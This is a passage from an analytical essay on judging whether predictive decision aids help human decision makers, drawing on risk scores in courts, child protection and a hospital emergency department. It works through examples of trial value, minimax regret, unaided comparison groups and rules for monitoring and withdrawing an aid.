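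The California figure counts backward from the victims, so it does not show that most decisions to screen out a report were wrong. The earlier reports may have been trivial, or a small part of a very large number of reports about children who were safe. The figure is still a strong reason to examine those decisions, and the agency did not need a risk score to calculate it. The same is true of comparisons between judges. A tool can prompt an agency to examine its decisions, but the evidence comes from the records and from the unaided group.

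A risk score can expose inconsistency without reducing it. In Virginia, some judges used the score much more than others, so similar defendants could now get different sentences depending on what their judges thought of the tool. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2019 study of bail by Alex Albright, who found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. Both patterns widened the racial gap. The score might not have had this effect if every judge had applied it in the same way.

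Critics say that the tools lent authority to proxies. The best evidence for this comes from Virginia, from researchers who were not hostile to the tools. Judges there gave substantial weight to a distinction that was close to meaningless at the cut-off. Defendants on either side of it were practically the same, but the ticked box still shortened sentences by about 23%. Even under ideal conditions, predictions of reoffending explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

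*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, reports that the judges, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Virginia judges in sex offender cases seem to have used low scores to justify leniency. In both cases, the score may have given judges a reason for a decision they already wanted to make. But interviews cannot establish how often that happens or what the judges would have decided without the scores, and the Dane County trial found that seeing a score had only a modest effect on a judge's decisions.

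There is less support for the claim that a flawed proxy must produce flawed decisions. The Colorado tool predicted the agency's own removals, which are a flawed proxy, yet staff who had the tool protected children better by a measure the agency did not control. In 2013, Virginia revised its nonviolent risk tool and dropped employment and marital status, two of the four factors that contributed most to the gap in scores between Black and white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that sentences, racial disparities or reoffending changed as a result. Critics who want such factors removed may still be right, since a court might consider it unfair to punish someone for being unemployed, whatever the effect on outcomes. That argument is about whether predictions should decide such cases at all, which an experiment cannot settle.

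### Faults that were visible before adoption

| Fault | Where it appeared | Sign before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew what the score would add | Kentucky, Virginia, Travis County | The validation study has no figure for how staff already treat people in each risk group |
| Staff were also pursuing a goal that the score ignored | Virginia | When past cases are scored, staff depart from the score in the same direction for one group, such as the young |
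| Staff treated a missing recommendation as a warning | Virginia | In a pilot, outcomes get worse for people without the recommendation |
| The effect faded | Kentucky, Travis County | Staff can ignore the tool without giving a reason, and the evaluation plan ends after a few months |
| The target was the agency's own decision | Allegheny County | The outcome cannot occur unless staff act first |
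| Live scores differed from the tested ones | Allegheny County | In a silent trial, scores recalculated from the full records do not match those on the screen |

Virginia could have noticed some of this during its pilot. It tested an earlier version of its nonviolent tool in six judicial circuits before taking it statewide, and when Stevenson and Doleac later analyzed those circuits, they found much the same results as in the rest of the state. The pilot version differed from the final one, so it could not have predicted the outcome exactly, but the commission could still have learned from it that ticking a box for some defendants did not reduce the number behind bars.

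The fading effect is the hardest to detect in advance, because an early evaluation will look good. Stevenson and Doleac think scores are unlikely to change policy unless judges face a penalty for departing from them. In Virginia, a judge who ignored the ticked box was still within the sentencing guidelines and did not have to explain the decision. But a penalty would also push judges to follow the score when it is wrong, or when they have a good reason to be lenient. A court could instead ask for a short written reason for each departure and review the reasons every few months. If judges keep citing the same consideration, such as a defendant's youth, the score is missing something they care about.

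Agencies can check a target such as foster care placement against an outcome that another organization records. Before choosing any tool, a child protection agency could link several years of its reports, including those it screened out, to hospital admissions. It would learn how many seriously injured children it had been told about but had not visited, and whether a proposed score would have ranked those children higher than its staff did.

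## Choosing to deploy, reject or measure first

Kentucky and Virginia gave their risk scores to every court at once, and researchers later had to estimate what judges would have done without the scores. The emergency department has not yet decided, and it has five options.

| Option | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Reject the aid | It fails a fixed floor, predicts the wrong thing, or would not be worth its price even if all went well |
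| Improve the existing process without it | A cheaper change would bring a similar gain |
| Measure first | The result could change the decision and would arrive in time to matter |
| Deploy to some patients | The aid might help or harm, or the evidence covers only one group of patients |
| Deploy to all patients | Staff do better with the aid in a live comparison, or its mistakes are cheap, visible and reversible |

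### Decisions that need no baseline

Managers can reject some aids without knowing how well their nurses perform. The Toronto kidney model flagged every scan and ranked patients no better than chance, so in that state it could not have helped any surgeon. Managers can also reject an aid that falls short of a legal minimum. Otherwise, a low score is a poor reason to reject an aid, because the nurses may do worse.

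A department can reject an aid without a live test if it predicts the wrong target, such as which patients nurses flag, or if it is too expensive. In the silent trial, nurses who acted on every alert would have found 80 more cases and raised 420 more false alarms. If the department accepts nine false alarms for each extra case found, the false alarms cancel out about 47 of those cases (420 / 9), leaving a net gain equivalent to about 33 cases. If the aid costs more than finding 33 more cases is worth to the department, it is not worth testing live.

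Adopting an aid without a baseline makes sense when its errors are minor, easy to notice and reversible. For example, software might copy a returning patient's address onto the triage form. A wrong address does little harm, the patient will probably notice it, and the clerk can go back to typing. An overlooked illness does serious harm, is hard to notice and cannot be undone. The Home Office's asylum summaries do not meet the conditions either, because a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing. Adopting an aid also stops being reversible if the department cuts a nursing post because of it.

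Improving the existing process tends to get the least attention because nobody is selling it. If the department's stricter nurses flagged as readily as their more generous colleagues, they would find 50 more cases a year and raise 230 more false alarms, a net gain of about 24 case-equivalents. According to *Learning health systems in primary care*, NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, ran randomized tests of ten of its existing practices in one year, including vaccination prompts and telephone scripts, to decide whether to keep or change each one. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes changes to one of the group's vaccination alerts. New wording hardly changed how often the alert appeared, so staff removed the button for dismissing it and turned it off in areas where patients have procedures. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and doctors ordered as many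 vaccinations as before.

Deploying a tool to everyone normally requires a live comparison with the existing process. Philadelphia's probation and parole department ran a randomized trial of a risk tool, and Jung and colleagues report that the tool reduced the burden on parolees without significantly increasing reoffending. An agency with such a result can adopt the tool for that benefit if the trial was large enough to rule out a serious increase in reoffending.

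### The choice at three exchange rates

The silent trial counted the cases caught and the false alarms raised by the nurses and by the aid. To convert each pair of counts into case-equivalents, the department can divide the false alarms by its exchange rate and subtract the result from the cases caught.

| Who decides | Cases found | False alarms | Value at a rate of 3 | Value at 5 | Value at 10 |
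|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 240 | 560 | **53** | 128 | 184 |
| Aid alone | 280 | 720 | 40 | **136** | 208 |
| A flag from either counts | 320 | 980 | −7 | 124 | **222** |

Of the three options, the nurses alone are best at exchange rates below 4, the aid alone is best between 4 and 6.5, and a flag from either is best above 6.5. At each threshold, the extra false alarms per extra case equal the exchange rate. At a rate of 5, the choice hardly matters because the aid leads the nurses by 8 case-equivalents, with a margin of error of about 24 either way.

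At the lower rates, reviewing only patients whom both the nurses and the aid flagged would beat all three. It would find 200 cases and raise 300 false alarms, for a net benefit of 100 case-equivalents at a rate of 3 and 140 at a rate of 5. But few hospitals would let software cancel a nurse's flag. A department with a rate of 3 could take the result as a sign that its nurses flag too many patients and ask them to raise their threshold.

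Nurses using the aid may not perform like any of these rows. If they act on half of the new alerts, they will find 280 cases and raise 770 false alarms. At a rate of 5, that is worth 126, slightly less than the nurses achieve now, although the aid alone was the best choice at that rate. At the department's own rate of 9, it is worth 194, against 178 for the nurses now. But if the nurses also began to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and missed 20 patients they would have found before, the value would fall to 174, and the aid would do slightly more harm than good. The value would fall less if they also raised fewer false alarms of their own. The silent trial cannot show which of these outcomes would occur.

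### What measuring first is worth

Suppose the managers think there is a 60% chance that the nurses would use the aid well and a 40% chance that they would use it badly. Used well, it gains 24 case-equivalents a year, which is what the department would get if nurses acted on 72% of the new alerts. Used badly, it loses 30, because the nurses ignore most alerts and look less carefully at patients whom the aid does not flag. The expected gains are:

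- deploy now: 0.6 × 24 − 0.4 × 30 = 2.4 a year
- learn the answer, then deploy only if the aid helps: 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 a year

Deploying now is worth an expected 2.4 found cases a year, or 12 over five years. Knowing the answer would raise the expected value to 14.4 a year. A six-month trial that settled the question would leave four and a half years at that rate, worth 64.8 found cases, even if no patient benefited from the aid during the trial. The department should therefore be willing to spend up to the equivalent of about 53 found cases on the trial.

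Any trial can give the wrong answer. If this one did so one time in five, whichever answer was true, the total would be about 41, still more than three times the value of deploying at once. A fallible trial can be very valuable because the managers start out so unsure.

Let *D* be the length of the trial in years and *T* the number of years over which the department expects to use the aid. Waiting gives up the expected gain for *D* years, and knowing the answer avoids the expected loss for all *T* years. Measuring first is better when

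*D* × 14.4 < *T* × 12

For an aid with a five-year life, the trial could last just over four years. The losses from delay can exceed the value of the trial's findings.

If the managers already put the chance of success at 95%, the condition becomes *D* × 22.8 < *T* × 1.5, and only a trial shorter than four months would be worth running. A six-month trial would yield 102.6 over the five years, against 106.5 for deploying at once.

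The trial may also be too slow. An ordinary randomized comparison of cases found would take the department five years. Because only half the patients would be aided, those years would yield 6 case-equivalents instead of 12, and by then the department might be replacing the aid. The faster design, in which reviewers follow up everyone the aid flags, would take 11 months and leave about 59 case-equivalents if it settled the question. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) warns that trials too small to detect a plausible effect can waste the effort of the organizations and people who take part.

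Finally, the aid may not last. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will have a limited life, because their performance declines, better ones appear or clinical practice changes. If the supplier replaces the model every year, an 11-month trial leaves one month in which to use the answer. The trial is then worth 1.2, compared with 2.4 for deploying at once. The department would do better to invest in things that outlast one version, such as a set of patients whose true condition reviewers have established. It can test the next model on their stored records.

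A trial is worth running only if some result would change the decision. Managers who have signed a five-year contract and would keep the aid whatever the result should skip the trial and save the reviewers' time.

These sums assume that a department that deploys to everyone never finds out whether the aid helps. Where mistakes are visible, the department finds out by using it. Six months of general use would then be worth 1.2 and the remaining years 64.8, a total of 66, which is slightly better than waiting. Adopting an aid with no baseline can therefore make sense when its errors are easy to see and undo.

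### Splitting patients when nobody can give odds

The 60% in that calculation is a guess, and managers may not agree on any number. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes rules for choosing when the evidence gives only a range of possible effects. One rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here means how much worse the chosen option does than the best option would have done, whereas Guerdan and colleagues use the word for any difference in performance.

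| Share of patients given the aid | Yearly regret if the aid helps | Yearly regret if it harms | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 44% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If a share *z* of patients get the aid, the department loses 24 × (1 − *z*) when the aid would have helped everyone, and 30 × *z* when it harms those who get it. Raising *z* reduces one loss and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

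24 × (1 − *z*) = 30 × *z*, which gives *z* = 24/54, or 44%

The largest regret is then 24 × 30 / 54, or 13.3 case-equivalents a year. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the same formula, the product of the two possible losses divided by their sum. If the department has to treat everyone alike, the rule is to reject the aid, since the possible gain of 24 is less than the possible loss of 30. Maximin, a more pessimistic rule that compares only the worst outcomes, also leads to rejection here, and would even if the possible gain were 200.

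Manski compares splitting to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. The department risks both withholding a good aid and imposing a bad one, but each on a smaller scale. If it assigns patients at random, the split is also a randomized trial, and the department can move toward using the aid for all patients or none as results arrive. A half-and-half split raises the largest regret only to 15 and makes the comparison more precise, so the department need not use exactly 44%.

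Regret can also guide the decision after an unclear trial. Many organizations keep the existing process unless the new one is significantly better. Manski objects that this treats the two possible mistakes, adopting a worse process and rejecting a better one, unequally and ignores how much harm each would do. Suppose the nurses would act on half the alerts, a gain of 16.7 case-equivalents a year. In a one-year trial on half the patients, the aided group would be ahead by about 8 on average, with a margin of error of 32 either way. Managers who insisted on significance would reject this useful aid more than nine times in ten. If they chose whichever process did better, counting false alarms, they would reject it about three times in ten. They would adopt useless aids more often, but choosing wrongly between two nearly equal options does little harm. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making*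 (2019) cites a proof that, in an evenly split trial of moderate size, choosing the better performer minimizes or nearly minimizes the largest regret.

### Objections to minimax regret

The rule ignores probabilities, even well-founded ones, so managers who were 95% sure that the aid helps would still give it to only 44% of patients. At the earlier odds of 60 to 40, the split has an expected benefit of about 1.1 a year, against 2.4 for full deployment. The department therefore gives up an expected 1.3 a year to protect against the worst case, which is justified only if it uses the split to learn whether the aid helps.

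When little is known, the rule can also favor the option people have tried least. Manski analyzes records of young male offenders in Utah, where judges sent 11% to residential confinement. Of those, 23% committed no new offense within two years, compared with 41% of the others. Without assumptions about how each group would have fared under the other sentence, the largest regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining nobody, so the rule would confine everyone. The rule favors confinement because 89% of the offenders were not confined, and the data don't rule out that confinement would have kept all of them from reoffending. Few people would accept that as a reason to confine them, and the calculation also omits the harm of confinement. An organization should narrow the range of possible effects, as the silent trial did, before it relies on the rule.

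The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that the rule's choice can also depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the department may not split its patients, so the rule rejects the aid. The supplier then offers a second product that would gain 40 if nurses use such alerts well and lose 50 if they use them badly. Refusing both products could now leave the department 40 worse off than the best option would, compared with 50 for the second product and still no more than 30 for the first, so the rule selects the first. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding a suitable option can make the rule select any choice that is best in at least one scenario. The rule's defenders can reply that a new product does change what the department stands to lose by refusing. But a supplier could take advantage of this by listing a product that it never expects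 to sell.

A plan chosen by the rule today may also fail the same rule once data arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out the additional axioms that prevent this. Managers can avoid some of the difficulty by writing down beforehand what they will do after each possible result.

Splitting patients also means treating similar people differently. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) distinguishes equal treatment in prospect, where everyone has the same chance of getting the aid, from equal treatment in result, where everyone gets the same thing. A random split provides only the first. Democracies usually insist on the second, but Manski lists exceptions that Americans accept, including random tax audits, jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery. Unlike these exceptions, randomized medical trials arose as a way to cope with uncertainty about what works,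 and medical ethics permits them only while nobody can say which treatment is better.

The arithmetic also assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's. Because the department's patients share a queue, using the aid for 44% of them may not produce 44% of the effect of using it for all of them.

### How general use destroys the baseline

Once every nurse sees the alerts for every patient, the department can only compare results before and after deployment, and that comparison becomes less reliable over time. Two years later, the baseline comes from different patients and probably some different nurses.

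The aid's accuracy also becomes harder to measure if staff can prevent what it predicts. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of those women fall ill. If the developers then retrain the score on the new records, it will rate such women as low risk and may stop recommending the aspirin that protected them. Recording who received aspirin does not fully solve the problem, because it is hard to tell which prescriptions the score caused. Women whom doctors scored but did not treat also cannot replace an unaided group.

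In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how acting on a model's alerts affects its measured accuracy. When alerts led doctors to treat an additional 16% of patients, the model's measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that prove right) about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. A hospital that saw those figures might mistake the effect of successful treatment for a failing model and withdraw the aid. Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction, which performed well in their simulations. It requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment itself works, and nobody can test whether the records contain everything needed for that estimate.

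A model can also look accurate because it does harm. For example, doctors may withhold treatment from patients it predicts will die, and those patients may then die because they weren't treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can keep ranking patients well after deployment while making their outcomes worse, and that its measured accuracy can fall even when it benefits patients.

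### Keeping an unaided comparison group

The most direct remedy is to keep hiding the aid for some patients, chosen at random. Hospitals already do this in trials. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, which tested prompts to complete patients' lists of diagnoses, the software generated and logged alerts for clinicians in the control group but never displayed them. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that runs unseen in the record system and randomly assigns eligible patients, to test whether a risk model speeds up the diagnosis of autoimmune disease. Hospitals set up these groups for studies, and keeping one after a study ends would be a further step.

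*Customs and INS* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, describes a related step. Border programs inspected random samples of traffic alongside the inspections that officers targeted, and the agencies could judge how well their targeting worked by comparing the violations found in each. Inspectors did not always follow the instructions for choosing the samples, so the samples were not always random. The comparison also tests targeting against random selection rather than against officers working unaided, but it reveals violations among people whom targeting would have missed.

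Software can also compromise such a sample. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a sample of returns to research unpaid tax. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the IRS now uses AI models to select these returns, without controls that fully meet accepted standards of accountability. A sample that models help to choose can still give sound estimates, but only if the agency knows each return's chance of selection.

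A larger unaided group measures the aid's benefit more precisely but withholds the aid from more patients. If the emergency department hid the alerts for one patient in ten, nurses would not see the alerts for about 28 sick patients a year. They would be expected to flag about 71% of these patients themselves, against 86% in the aided group. The margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 17 points after one year and 12 after two, so the department would need two years to confirm a benefit of that size. If the aid gains 24 case-equivalents a year, hiding it from a tenth of patients gives up 2.4 of them. If the aid later became harmful, the department would lose 27 case-equivalents for each year that nobody noticed.

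Keeping a group of patients whose care the score does not influence can cost less per patient in a larger organization. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total cost can grow as slowly as the two-thirds power of the number of patients. At that rate, a hospital group with eight times as many patients would have four times the cost, or half as much per patient. If the developers never update the score, or update it using patients whose care it influenced, the cost grows at least in proportion to the number of patients.

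Nurses will carry what they learn from the alerts into the unaided cases, or lose the habit of looking for themselves. Their results on unaided cases then no longer show how they performed before the aid arrived, but do show what would happen if the department switched it off today, which matters more when deciding whether to withdraw it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that, where it is ethical, some staff should be assigned only to unaided cases.

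Hiding alerts is harder to defend in routine use than during a trial. Ansari and colleagues point out that hiding the output for randomly chosen patients amounts to a perpetual trial, and that once clinicians rely on an aid, withholding it may put patients at risk. *Transforming sepsis management* adds that hidden predictions complicate informed consent and the requirement that doctors be uncertain which group is better off.

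Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that an aid nobody can safely update ends up giving worse predictions to everyone, whereas leaving one group unaided limits the harm to that group. They accept that the argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. The argument is strongest where ordinary care already catches most cases and a miss does little harm, as with tooth decay. For sepsis or a heart attack, an aid that has reduced deaths in a good trial should go to everyone, and the hospital should accept knowing less as a result.

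A middle course is to hide alerts at random only for patients slightly above the aid's threshold. If the department has set the threshold by its exchange rate, a patient exactly at the threshold gains nothing on balance from an urgent examination, so patients slightly above it lose little on average when their alerts are hidden. The comparison shows whether the threshold is still in the right place, but it doesn't measure the effect of alerts for patients with very high scores, because the nurses would always see those.

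### Limits, a review date and the power to withdraw

Keeping an unaided group is of little use if nobody has to act on the results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for studies of how clinical AI performs and is monitored after its development. The search found 18, few of which examined live use. Monitoring was easier to act on when there was a way to correct the problem and someone was clearly responsible for doing so.

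The department should write its limits before the aid goes live, when nobody yet has a reputation or a budget tied to keeping it. They might look like this:

| What the department watches | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged by the aid, normally about 19 a week | More than 40 or fewer than 5 | Hide the alerts that day and look for a fault |
| The supplier's model | Any new version | Run it silently before nurses see it |
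| Sick patients whom the aid does not flag | Nurses with the aid find clearly fewer of them than nurses without it | Retrain the nurses, and pause the aid if the gap remains |
| Extra false alarms per extra case, compared with the unaided group | More than nine at the yearly review | Withdraw the aid unless its other benefits justify keeping it |

The weekly count catches technical faults within days, and the yearly comparison catches an aid that works as designed but does not help. None of these limits sets a minimum accuracy for the aid, because measured accuracy can fall when an aid helps and stay the same when it does harm.

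A review needs a fixed date, because an aid that causes no scandal can otherwise run for decades without one. GAO found that some risk scores in a program the IRS uses to select tax returns for audit had not been updated since 2001. The program's main performance measure was the share of audits that led to no change in the return. Like the emergency department's 30%, that measure covers only the cases already picked. The safest arrangement is for the aid to switch off on the review date unless managers have looked at the results and renewed it.

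Someone outside the project, such as a senior doctor who had no part in choosing the supplier, also needs the authority to switch the aid off without waiting for a committee. The contract must allow this without a penalty. Nurses must be able to work without the aid from the day it is switched off, and they will stay in practice if they still see some patients without it.
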